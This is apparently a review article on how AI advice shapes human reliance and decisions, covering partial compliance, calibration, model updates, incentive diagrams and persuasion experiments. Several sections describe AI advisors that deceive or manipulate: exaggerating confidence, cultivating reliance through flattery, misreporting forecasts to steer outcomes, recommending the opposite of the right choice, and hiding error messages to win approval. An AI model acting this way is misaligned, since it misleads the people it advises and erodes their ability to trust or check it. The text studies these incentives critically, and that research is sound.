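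π_alg is what the AI recommends, π_base is the person's habit, and π_eff is what the person ends up doing.

Their example can be told as a medical story. A doctor can start a patient on the usual treatment or a new one. The new one is slightly better if the doctor takes the right next step, but the doctor has never prescribed it and would by default take a harmful next step. With one choice of numbers, the usual treatment scores 0.5 and the new one, managed correctly, scores 0.55. An AI that assumes the doctor will follow all of its advice recommends the new treatment. But a doctor who follows half of the advice starts half of the patients on it and then takes the wrong next step with half of those, so the average score drops to 0.275, below the 0.5 the doctor would score without any advice. Recommending the new treatment is worthwhile only if the doctor follows more than 95% of the advice.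 Otherwise the AI should recommend the usual treatment, which has the same effect as staying silent.

The remedy is to choose recommendations that optimize π_eff rather than π_alg. This is no harder than an ordinary planning problem. If the developer knows θ and the person's habit, the resulting π_eff is provably never worse than the habit alone. In a simulation of machine maintenance where the person's habit was never to repair anything, ignoring partial compliance reduced the return by up to 13.34% of what was achievable. With a more sensible habit, the largest loss was about 4%.

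The result doesn't apply to separate cases, such as patients who arrive one at a time and don't affect each other. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in such cases partial compliance lowers the return but doesn't change the best recommendation. In the 1,000-case example, an AI that knew every answer should always give it, no matter how rarely the person followed it. The specialist is worth considering only because a real model will inevitably make errors on some cases.

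Some field evidence supports adapting advice to the people who receive it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where the system changed its box-size recommendations for orders on which workers would probably overrule it. Workers deviated from the advice 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%. But the original algorithm ignored that some items fold or compress, which the workers could see, so the changes may have helped partly by making the advice better, not just easier to follow.

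### Overstating the AI's confidence

A developer can also change the confidence that people see without changing the answers. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. Participants moved their mark only about half the time, even though the advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone.

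Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the mark and another to predict how far. They then looked for a way of altering the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If c is the real confidence, people see

$$c_{\text{shown}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\,\ell+\beta)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With α = 1, setting β = 0 leaves the AI's confidence unchanged, while β = 1 raises 60% to 80% and 90% to 96%. The recommended answer and the order of the confidences stay the same. The best-fitting version exaggerated the AI's confidence, raising it sharply even when it was low.

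They randomly assigned new participants to see either the real or the altered confidence. In the United States, the altered confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In Britain, where they ran only the painting and city tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The improvement across both countries was significant (p = 0.009).

Exaggeration helped here because the advice was more accurate than the people on every task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study people who lean towards accepting advice. When the AI was more accurate than the person, this tendency helped more as the person got better at telling right advice from wrong. The pattern reversed when the person was more accurate. In the 1,000-case example, where the person and the AI are equally accurate overall, exaggeration would not help if it made people follow the AI more by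 the same amount on both types of case.

### The objection that this misleads people

Mozannar and colleagues object that the technique "deliberately misleads" people about the AI's ability. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead its users. They say the technique isn't suitable for practical use, and that they aimed to show why developers should model how people respond to advice.

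One possible defence is that the person's resulting belief matters more than the number on the screen. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people may not fully grasp what a confidence of 0.7 means, and that a higher number could work as a nudge. If somebody reacts to "70%" as most people would to "60%", showing "80%" might leave them with a more accurate belief. But the alteration is the same for everybody, so someone who already interprets percentages correctly will end up overconfident. People also use the number for other things, as when a doctor repeats it to a patient or uses it to decide whether another test is worthwhile.

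A developer could instead tell people that the number is the strength of a recommendation, not the chance that it's right. That would remove the false claim but might also remove the gain, and the experiment didn't test such a label.

It seems better to seek the same benefit without exaggeration. IntegrAI's recommendations leave the AI's output unchanged, although adding them to the lessons didn't improve accuracy. Human-aligned recalibration changes the number, but the new number is still a true frequency. Exaggeration would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand their capabilities and limits.

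The benefit of exaggerated confidence may not last once people notice the exaggeration. Participants in the experiment knew roughly how accurate the advice was overall but never learned whether individual answers were right, and Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't study how people adapt over time. In a job with regular feedback, people would eventually find that answers marked "96%" are right only 90% of the time. If they learn to correct for the exaggeration, they do no better than they would with accurate numbers. The developer could exaggerate further, but only up to 100%. If people decide that the numbers mean nothing, they may reject advice that deserves high confidence and do worse than with accurate numbers. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it fits Rechkemmer and Yin's result on observed accuracy and stated confidence.

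### Training a language model on the person's decision

A developer can train the whole explanation when a language model writes it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a system chose among analyses that a language model had written. The system predicted how each would affect the person, then showed the one most likely to lead to a target decision. The target came from statistically combining the person's own answer with the AI's.

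Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained the model that writes the explanations. The task was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations gave no verdict, only features to look for. Training had three stages:

1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw explanations from three leading language models. The volunteers were right just 51.3% of the time.
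2. They trained a simulator to predict, from a text and an explanation, how likely people are to answer "AI". It correctly predicted 71% of decisions about texts it hadn't seen.
3. They trained another language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that the simulator predicted would lead people to the right answer.

If q is the predicted chance that the person decides correctly, the reward is

$$r=\max\{1+\log q,\,-5\}$$

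An explanation with q = 0.9 receives a reward of about 0.9, one with q = 0.5 receives 0.3, and one with q = 0.1 receives −1.3. The logarithm penalizes explanations especially heavily when they lead people confidently to the wrong answer. The reward depends on whether the person is right, not on whether they follow the AI. Rewarding explanations for getting people to follow the AI would create a different incentive.

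In a randomised experiment, people who saw the new explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. This was 8 to 12% better than with other training methods, including one that rewarded the model for its own right answers and one that used another AI's preferences between explanations. Because the experiment used real people, the model can't have succeeded merely by exploiting mistakes in the simulator.

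It is less clear how the explanations helped. Shu and colleagues note that language models are good at this task on their own. A model that can correctly classify a text as AI-written could earn the reward by listing whichever features make people suspicious, even if those features are poor evidence. That would improve people's accuracy on this task without teaching them anything, and it would raise the same objection as exaggerated confidence. Testing people afterwards on new texts without explanations would help to show whether the explanations had taught them to judge texts or only steered their answers.

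*ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to pick out information that would let an ideal decision-maker decide better than they could with an existing recommendation alone. This avoids rewarding persuasion, and the model gets no credit for claims that the source material doesn't support. But because the reward assumes an ideal decision-maker, the model can earn it for a useful fact that real people would ignore.

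### Updates that break what people have learned

Replacing an advisor trained for one reliance policy with a more accurate model can also lower the combined accuracy of the person and the AI if the person keeps the same policy. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example changes from 95% accuracy on type A and 60% on type B to 80% and 95%. Its own accuracy rises from 77.5% to 87.5%. But someone who still follows it only on type A is now right on 80% of the cases of each type, so their combined accuracy falls from 87.5% to 80%. The best policy is now to follow the AI on every case, which gives 87.5%, so even a person who relearns when to rely on the AI does no better than before the change.

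*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. Workers could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get the right answer themselves and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

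After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85% for some workers. They earned more than workers who kept the old AI if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but less if it did.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both the old and the new AI get right}}{\text{cases that the old AI gets right}}$$

In the 1,000-case example, C can be at most about 90%, because the new AI must be wrong on at least 75 of the 775 cases the old AI got right. All 75 are type A cases, where the person trusts the AI.

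Ordinary retraining can do much worse. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and retrained them on 5,000. A model that predicted hospital deaths became more accurate, but got only 40% of the old model's right answers right again. That is an extreme update to a small, old model, so current systems may behave differently. The remedy is to add an extra penalty to the training loss L:

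$$L_c=L+\lambda_c\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{the old AI was right}\}\cdot L$$

The updated AI's errors on cases that the old AI got right count 1 + λ_c times as much as its other errors. In tests, developers could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making them highly compatible lowered accuracy noticeably.

Protecting every old answer is also wasteful if the person ignored many of them. In the example, only the answers on type A need protecting. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users and often got a better balance between compatibility and accuracy, but some versions made the balance worse for some users. The alternative, installing the best model and teaching people about it again, makes more sense when updates are rare or the improvement is large.

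### When a better AI makes people try less

Even an update that introduces no new errors can change how hard people work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, using an economic model of an organisation, an employee and an AI. The employee puts in effort e, which equals their probability of finding the option they like best. The AI finds the organisation's favourite option with probability E. If the employee has the final say, they choose their own favourite when they find it and otherwise take the AI's suggestion.

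Let b be the value to the employee of their favourite option, and βb the value to them of the organisation's favourite. If effort costs g(e), the employee chooses e so that

$$g'(e)=(1-E\beta)\,b$$

The left side is what the employee loses by putting in a little more effort, and the right side is what they gain by finding their own favourite instead of depending on the AI. A more capable AI makes this gain smaller, so the employee puts in less effort even though they still make the final decision.

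The organisation can lose from this. Suppose its favourite option is worth 1 to it and the employee's favourite is worth 0.8. With b = β = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, effort is simply 1 − E:

| AI capability (E) | Employee's effort | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.89 |

Here a mediocre AI is worse than none, and the AI has to find the best option more than 80% of the time to be worth having. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation may prefer an unreliable or biased AI, since people work harder when they don't like the AI's suggestions. If effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, a better AI still benefits the organisation.

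This result is theoretical, without data, and the size of the effect depends on how much less effort people make. But it suggests that a developer who measures a person's unaided accuracy once and treats it as fixed could miss a later drop. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-case example improves from 95% to 99% on type A and stays the same on type B. Someone who follows it only on type A should improve from 87.5% to 89.5% overall. If they also become less careful, and their own accuracy on type B falls from 80% to 76%, they stay at 87.5%.

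## Finding out whether the advisor gains by influencing the person

Advice can persuade a person, unlike a software router, to send more cases to the AI. People decide where to send a case based on what they believe about the case, the AI and themselves, and advice can change all of those beliefs. If changing them also raises the advisor's reward, the advisor has an incentive to influence the person. Many rewards create this incentive, and a developer can often detect it before training by drawing a diagram of what affects what.

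### Incentive diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams for this. Such a diagram contains the AI's decision, its reward and whatever else matters, and an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. If an advisor's reward depends on how the person's choice turns out, the diagram includes this path:

$$\text{advice}\rightarrow\text{person's beliefs}\rightarrow\text{final decision}\rightarrow\text{outcome}\rightarrow\text{reward}$$

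To define an incentive exactly, let U be the reward, o what the advisor observes, and X_d the beliefs that the person would hold after some alternative advice d. The advisor has an incentive to control the person's beliefs if, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid o\,]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid o\,]$$

The left side is the expected reward if the person got the usual advice but held the beliefs that d would have produced. If changing only the beliefs changes the expected reward, the beliefs are a means of earning it. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the AI's decision, through the beliefs, to the reward.

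Their example is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so there is a path from the system's recommendations through the user's opinions to its reward. The system might get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. A mammography AI that learns only from past images with known diagnoses has no such path, because a radiologist's current beliefs can't change its score. If the hospital later retrains it to produce alerts that radiologists accept, the retraining creates one.

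If the diagram is correct and has no path through the person's beliefs, the advisor has no incentive to change those beliefs. Almost every useful advisor has such a path, but it shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The developer therefore also has to ask which changes in belief would benefit the advisor.

An advisor with an incentive to influence people may also never act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list several reasons, including too little data or training, limited ability, and training that settles for a good-enough strategy. The time horizon also matters, because a recommender can't get somebody addicted in a single step. Conversely, a language model may manipulate people without being rewarded for it, because it learned from human writing that contains manipulation.

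### Four rewards compared

Suppose the AI earns a point each time the person follows its advice. In the 1,000-case example, the person does best by following it on type A only, which means following it in 500 cases and getting 87.5% of decisions right. If the AI persuades them to follow it on type B as well, its reward doubles from 500 to 1,000 points, but combined accuracy falls to 77.5%.

Rewarding agreement between the advice and the final decision creates a second problem. An advisor that can predict the person's own answers could repeat them and earn the full reward without influencing the person. Agreement would be 100%, and accuracy would again be 77.5%, because that is what the person scores alone.

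**Approval.** A person who rates advice as soon as they get it is rating how good it seems, so the advisor's reward may not depend on how the advice turns out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) has an example of what the person can lose. An AI installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, they run it only when the installation worked, and get 0.5 on average.

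An AI with the same reward as the person therefore turns logging on. But Emmons and colleagues cite a proof by Lang and colleagues that training on human feedback can reward an AI for hiding error messages, since people rate its work more highly when they don't see the errors.

**Accuracy of the advisor's own forecasts.** This reward looks safer, because squared error is a standard way to encourage honest forecasts. If an event has probability p and the advisor says p, its expected squared error is

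$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Any other forecast does worse. But that assumes that the forecast can't affect which event gets scored, and advice often does.

Suppose a person is choosing between option A, which has a 60% chance of success, and option B, which has a 10% chance. An honest advisor expects to lose 0.24 if the person chooses A and 0.09 if they choose B. If the advisor instead says that A has only a 5% chance and B a 10% chance, the person chooses B. The forecast for B was honest, and nobody scores the false forecast for A because the person didn't choose it. The advisor cuts its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.09, while the person's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%.

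Here the advisor gains when the outcome is predictable, whether it is success or failure. If A succeeded with probability 0.97, the advisor's expected loss would be about 0.03, and it would gain by steering the person towards A. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive for recommender systems, which may earn more engagement by making users more predictable.

Rewarding the advisor for the quality of the final decision gives it the same goal as the person, if the developer measures quality the way the person would. But the advisor can still gain by influencing the person. In the 1,000-case example, someone who always ignores the AI scores 77.5%, and truthfully explaining the AI's strengths and weaknesses could raise that to 87.5%. A false claim that the AI is always right on type A and always wrong on type B could have the same effect, and would earn the advisor the same reward because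 the reward depends only on the decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence could improve accuracy, so this reward would favour that distortion too.

### Building reliance over a long relationship

These examples mostly concern single decisions. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models an advisor that earns approval in each of many rounds, and asks when it gains by making the person more reliant. His example is somebody who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they can't work out the route alone.

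The person's reliance is one number, ε, the probability that they do what the advice says in a given round. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here m_t is the message in round t, and η(m_t) is how strongly it builds reliance. The factor 1 − ε_t makes reliance grow more slowly as it nears 100%, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If the advisor builds reliance at the same rate in every round, ε approaches η/(η + δ).

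In each round, the advisor chooses between two kinds of message:

- *Answer* gives the most helpful reply and builds no reliance.
- *Cultivate* gives a slightly less helpful reply that builds reliance at rate η, for example by flattering the person.

The advisor's reward is the person's approval:

$$r(m,\varepsilon)=q(m)+\alpha\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is approval of the message's content, which is lower by c for a cultivating message. The second is extra approval that comes from reliance itself. Oberman reasons that people who already defer to an advisor question it less and so rate the same answer more highly.

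Cultivating is therefore an investment. It costs c now and raises reliance by η(1 − ε) from the next round, which brings in extra approval until the added reliance fades. If a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now, cultivating once is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\gamma\,\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}>c$$

Setting ε = 0 and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

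$$\gamma^*=\frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c(1-\delta)}$$

At or below this threshold, the best strategy is always to answer. Above it, cultivating pays when reliance is low. With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. If reliance doesn't fade, the best strategy is to cultivate first, stop once the remaining gain no longer covers the cost, and answer from then on. For someone who starts with no reliance, the same numbers give these results:

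| Weight on the next round (γ) | Gain from the first cultivating message | Cost | Rounds of cultivating | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 229 | 90% |

Every row uses the same approval formula. An advisor that does best by answering honestly in a short relationship can do best by cultivating reliance in a long one, so a test made up of short conversations could miss the problem. Developers can also limit the length of the relationship, for instance by resetting the AI's memory.

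### What the model assumes about the person

Oberman measures harm by what the person can still guarantee, whatever the advisor says. In his simplest example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the advisor, they would always choose the hard task. Both kinds of message direct them to the easy one, so if they rely on the advice 47% of the time, they get an average of 0.53 per round instead of 1.

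The growth in reliance follows from the model, but the harmful direction of the advice is assumed. Approval doesn't depend on which task the advisor recommends, so recommending the hard task would get the advisor just as much approval. The person would then lose nothing in practice, but Oberman would still count them as less powerful because they couldn't fully resist if the advice changed. That is a reasonable way to measure vulnerability, but it doesn't predict that people will be worse off.

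The result also depends on the model's assumption that approval rises with reliance. If α is zero, the advisor never gains by cultivating. Reliant users might well give higher ratings, but they might also expect more and complain more. Oberman doesn't estimate α, η or c from data, so 0.909 only illustrates the formula.

In Oberman's model, reliance never responds to the quality of the advice. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback did respond to quality. Oberman leaves this response out deliberately because he wants guarantees that hold regardless of the advice's quality. But it matters for the advisor's incentive, because if helpful answers built reliance faster than flattery did, an advisor that gained from reliance would have a reason to be helpful.

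A single number also leaves out which advice a person follows, so the model can't represent someone who becomes more reliant only where the advice is good.

Finally, when people in the model don't follow the advice, they ignore its content. A real driver advised to make an unexpected turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman acknowledges that someone who uses the advice this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model, so his figures may overstate the loss. He also leaves out that people may lose skills they no longer practise and that advice may change what they want, both of which could make things worse.

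### Recommending the opposite

An advisor can have a reason to mislead even when it shares the person's goal. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches buildings ahead of a human partner. After scanning each building, the robot recommends whether the partner should put on heavy protective gear. Using the gear takes time, but going in without it is dangerous if there is a threat inside. The robot's reward depends only on the time spent and the harm to the partner.

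They compared two models of what a distrustful person does. In the "disuse" model, the person ignores the robot and uses their own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Here is an invented example in which the person follows the robot 20% of the time, the robot knows the right choice, and the person's own judgement is right 60% of the time:

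| When not following the robot, the person | Right choices after an honest recommendation | Right choices after the opposite recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses their own judgement | 68% | 48% |
| Does the opposite | 20% | 80% |

Under reverse psychology, the robot does best by recommending the opposite of the right choice whenever trust is low. The person then sees that the recommendation was wrong and trusts the robot even less, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends next. Very low trust becomes as useful to the robot as very high trust. Failures also reduce trust faster than successes build it, so when trust is near the middle, the robot's best policy is to lower it.

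When an accurate robot worked with a partner who practised reverse psychology, the average mission score was −798 if trust started at 67% and −768 if it started at 33%, so low trust helped slightly. When the robot assumed reverse psychology but the low-trust partner used their own judgement, the score was −809, compared with −711 for a robot with the right model of the partner. A bonus for gaining trust removed most of the reversals, but it lowered the score to −833 with a low-trust partner who did practise reverse psychology.

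No people took part in the simulation. Guo, Shi and Yang cite research on reverse psychology between people, but this is weak support for a rule that people routinely do the opposite of what a robot recommends. The result is more useful as a warning about models of reliance. If a developer trains an advisor on a wrong model of people, the advisor can gain an incentive to mislead that it would not have with real users.

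### Compensating for another AI

A more realistic reason for an advisor to misstate its view is that people may also ask another AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor, such as a company's forecasting system, whose users may also consult a personal assistant. The advisor can predict what the assistant will say, but doesn't know whether a given user will ask it. The user averages their own estimate with the advice they get, giving more weight to the sources they trust more.

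Suppose the right figure and the user's own estimate are both 100. Their personal AI's estimate is 80, and the user gives it twice as much weight as either the advisor's figure or their own. If every user consults the personal AI and the advisor honestly reports 100, the user's weighted average is 90. If the advisor reports 140 instead, the average is 100.

If only half of users consult the personal AI, no single number works for everyone. Let p be the chance that a user consults it, r_A the advisor's weight relative to the user's own estimate, and t the personal AI's weight divided by the combined weight of the other two. The advisor should then move its advice away from the personal AI's by

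$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{r_A}\Big)\frac{p\,t}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}$$

times the gap between the right figure and the personal AI's. With p = 0.5 and r_A = t = 1, this factor is 0.4, so the advisor says 108. Users who consult the personal AI settle on 92 instead of 90, but users who don't settle on 104 instead of 100. The average squared error falls from 50 to 40, and people who never asked the other AI bear part of the cost.

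The advisor distorts its advice more as consulting the personal AI becomes more common. Greater trust in the personal AI first increases the distortion and then reduces it, because the advisor can't influence people much once they give its advice little weight. The remaining error is zero if everybody or nobody consults the personal AI, and largest somewhere in between.

Liu and Sinchaisri also wrote recommendations in advance and showed them to 69 people in an online forecasting experiment. Simple compensation, which assumed that people weighted both AIs equally and ignored their own estimate, lowered the average error compared with unadjusted advice. Some error remained, partly because people gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate.

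In this model, the advisor's target may be the truth or whatever figure suits the organisation that runs it, and the formula is the same in both cases. Like exaggerated confidence, the adjustment stops working once users learn to correct for it.

### When the person knows the advisor's goal

Economists call advice "cheap talk" when giving it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds nobody. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, an informed sender with its own goal sends a message, and the receiver decides how much to believe it and how to act.

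Suppose a bank's AI knows what share of their savings a customer should put into a fund for their own benefit, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The bank does best if the customer invests ten percentage points more than that. If the customer believed every figure, the AI would earn the bank more by adding ten points. A customer who knew this would subtract ten, and the AI would then earn the bank more by adding twenty, so honest reporting of the exact share would not last.

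A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the AI recommends "low" if the right share is below 30% and "high" otherwise. The customer then picks the middle of the recommended range, 15% or 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, the bank's ideal is 40%, which is equally far from both responses, so the bank gains nothing by switching messages. At any other share, switching would make the bank worse off. The customer learns something true, but much less than the AI knows. If the bank's ideal were 25 points or more above the customer's, even a choice between "low" and "high" would not be credible.

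Knowing the advisor's goal therefore protects people from believing its exaggerations, but it doesn't give them the information they are missing. Most users also lack this protection, because they don't know what reward was used to train the AI they are talking to.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

Emmons and colleagues study games in which the person and the AI have exactly the same reward, but only the person knows their own preferences. They find three reasons why the AI might still hide information from the person, and illustrate all three with computing tasks.

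An assistant may hide information because it has no other way to communicate what it knows. For example, a person might ask for a list of available software versions when the assistant knows that only some of them work on the machine. If the assistant can't send a message, it does best by removing the incompatible versions from the list. If two of five versions are compatible, a person choosing at random would succeed 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide versions if it can explain which ones work. The proof assumes that explaining takes no time or effort and that the person understands, which isn't always true.

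Hiding information can also reveal what the person prefers. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that both lack a strong graphics processor. If the assistant makes one computer appear to have such a processor, the choice shows whether the person cares about graphics, and the assistant can use that knowledge in later decisions. This misleads the person, but the harm to the current choice may be small compared with the later benefit. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the person can state their preferences directly.

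The last reason is that people make mistakes. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value:

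$$P(\text{better setting})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the expected difference in value. After reading the summary, the person expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time. After reading the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7. The summary gives an average value of 3.93 and the manual 3.86. The advantage is small and depends on the model, but short summaries are common for much the same reason.

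None of this has to give the person false beliefs. If they know the assistant's policy, they can allow for what it hides and work out from the shortened software list which versions are compatible. They learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues call the behaviour "observation interference" rather than deception.

### Informing and manipulating

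Since even a helpful advisor gains by influencing people, an incentive to influence can't be the whole definition of manipulation. An AI tutor that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition, but identify four features that definitions draw on:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person raises the system's reward.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it plans the influence to achieve something, as opposed to doing it by accident. This is a claim about a reliable pattern of behaviour, not about having a mind.
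- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence.

Each is hard to measure. Judging intent may require reading a plan inside a model, which nobody can do. Judging harm requires estimating what would have happened without the AI, and people's beliefs change all the time without any AI. Asking people whether they noticed the influence isn't reliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question may prompt them to say yes.

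Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their terms, influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully accept it and coercion if they don't. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane could tell you about real crashes.

In all of the following examples, the influence raises the advisor's reward and is part of its best strategy, so the differences lie in covertness and harm:

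| Influence | Hidden from the person? | Person worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully explaining where the AI is weak | No | No |
| Removing incompatible software versions and saying so | No | No |
| Removing them without saying so | Yes | No |
| Saying 140 instead of 100 to offset a personal AI | Yes | Only if they didn't consult it |
| Talking down an option to make forecasts easier | Yes | Yes |

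The open explanations inform people, and talking down the better option is manipulation under any of these definitions. The two cases in between are harder to classify. They would count as manipulation if the definition requires only hidden, deliberate influence, but mostly wouldn't if it requires harm.

For those cases, a developer can ask whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Explaining how the assistant shortened the software list makes the list more useful, but a person who learns that the advisor says 140 when it means 100 can correct for the exaggeration. The test doesn't settle every case, since graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can affect people who know why they are there. Carroll and colleagues consider such pictures borderline, because they change behaviour without adding information, yet don't clearly seem manipulative.

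## Evidence that AI advisors influence the people they advise

A reward that favours influence matters in practice only if AI advice can change what people do and training on that reward teaches the advisor to do so. The theory of cultivated reliance also assumes that people can grow more reliant on an advisor as they keep using it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If researchers instruct an AI to persuade people and it succeeds, they learn how much an AI can influence people, but not whether ordinary training would produce an AI that tries to.

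### Can AI advice change decisions?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated them again. The researchers randomly gave each person a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or one that also had a set of psychological tactics. These are the shares of decisions that moved to a harmful option:

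| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant, which still leaves a large difference. The tactics made no detectable difference, so a hidden goal was enough to influence people. But the participants had nothing to lose by going along with the AI, so they had little reason to question it. People spending their own money might be more careful. Each of the six groups also had only about 39 people.

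Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four larger experiments with 6,923 people in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The AI persuaders included recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

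| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

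Some participants may have changed their ratings out of politeness or to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue against this explanation because part of the effect lasted. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This supports a small lasting change, but doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that faded.

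The fourth experiment's results are harder to explain by politeness, because agreeing cost people money. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3p more after talking to an AI and 6.6p more after talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The canvassers might have done better face to face. Real fundraising by chatbot could also be less effective, because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation.

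An AI can also impress people without measurably changing what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked about 420 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the choice with GPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. People found the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Judging by the reported averages, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by as much as £1,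 compared with no advice (95% CI).

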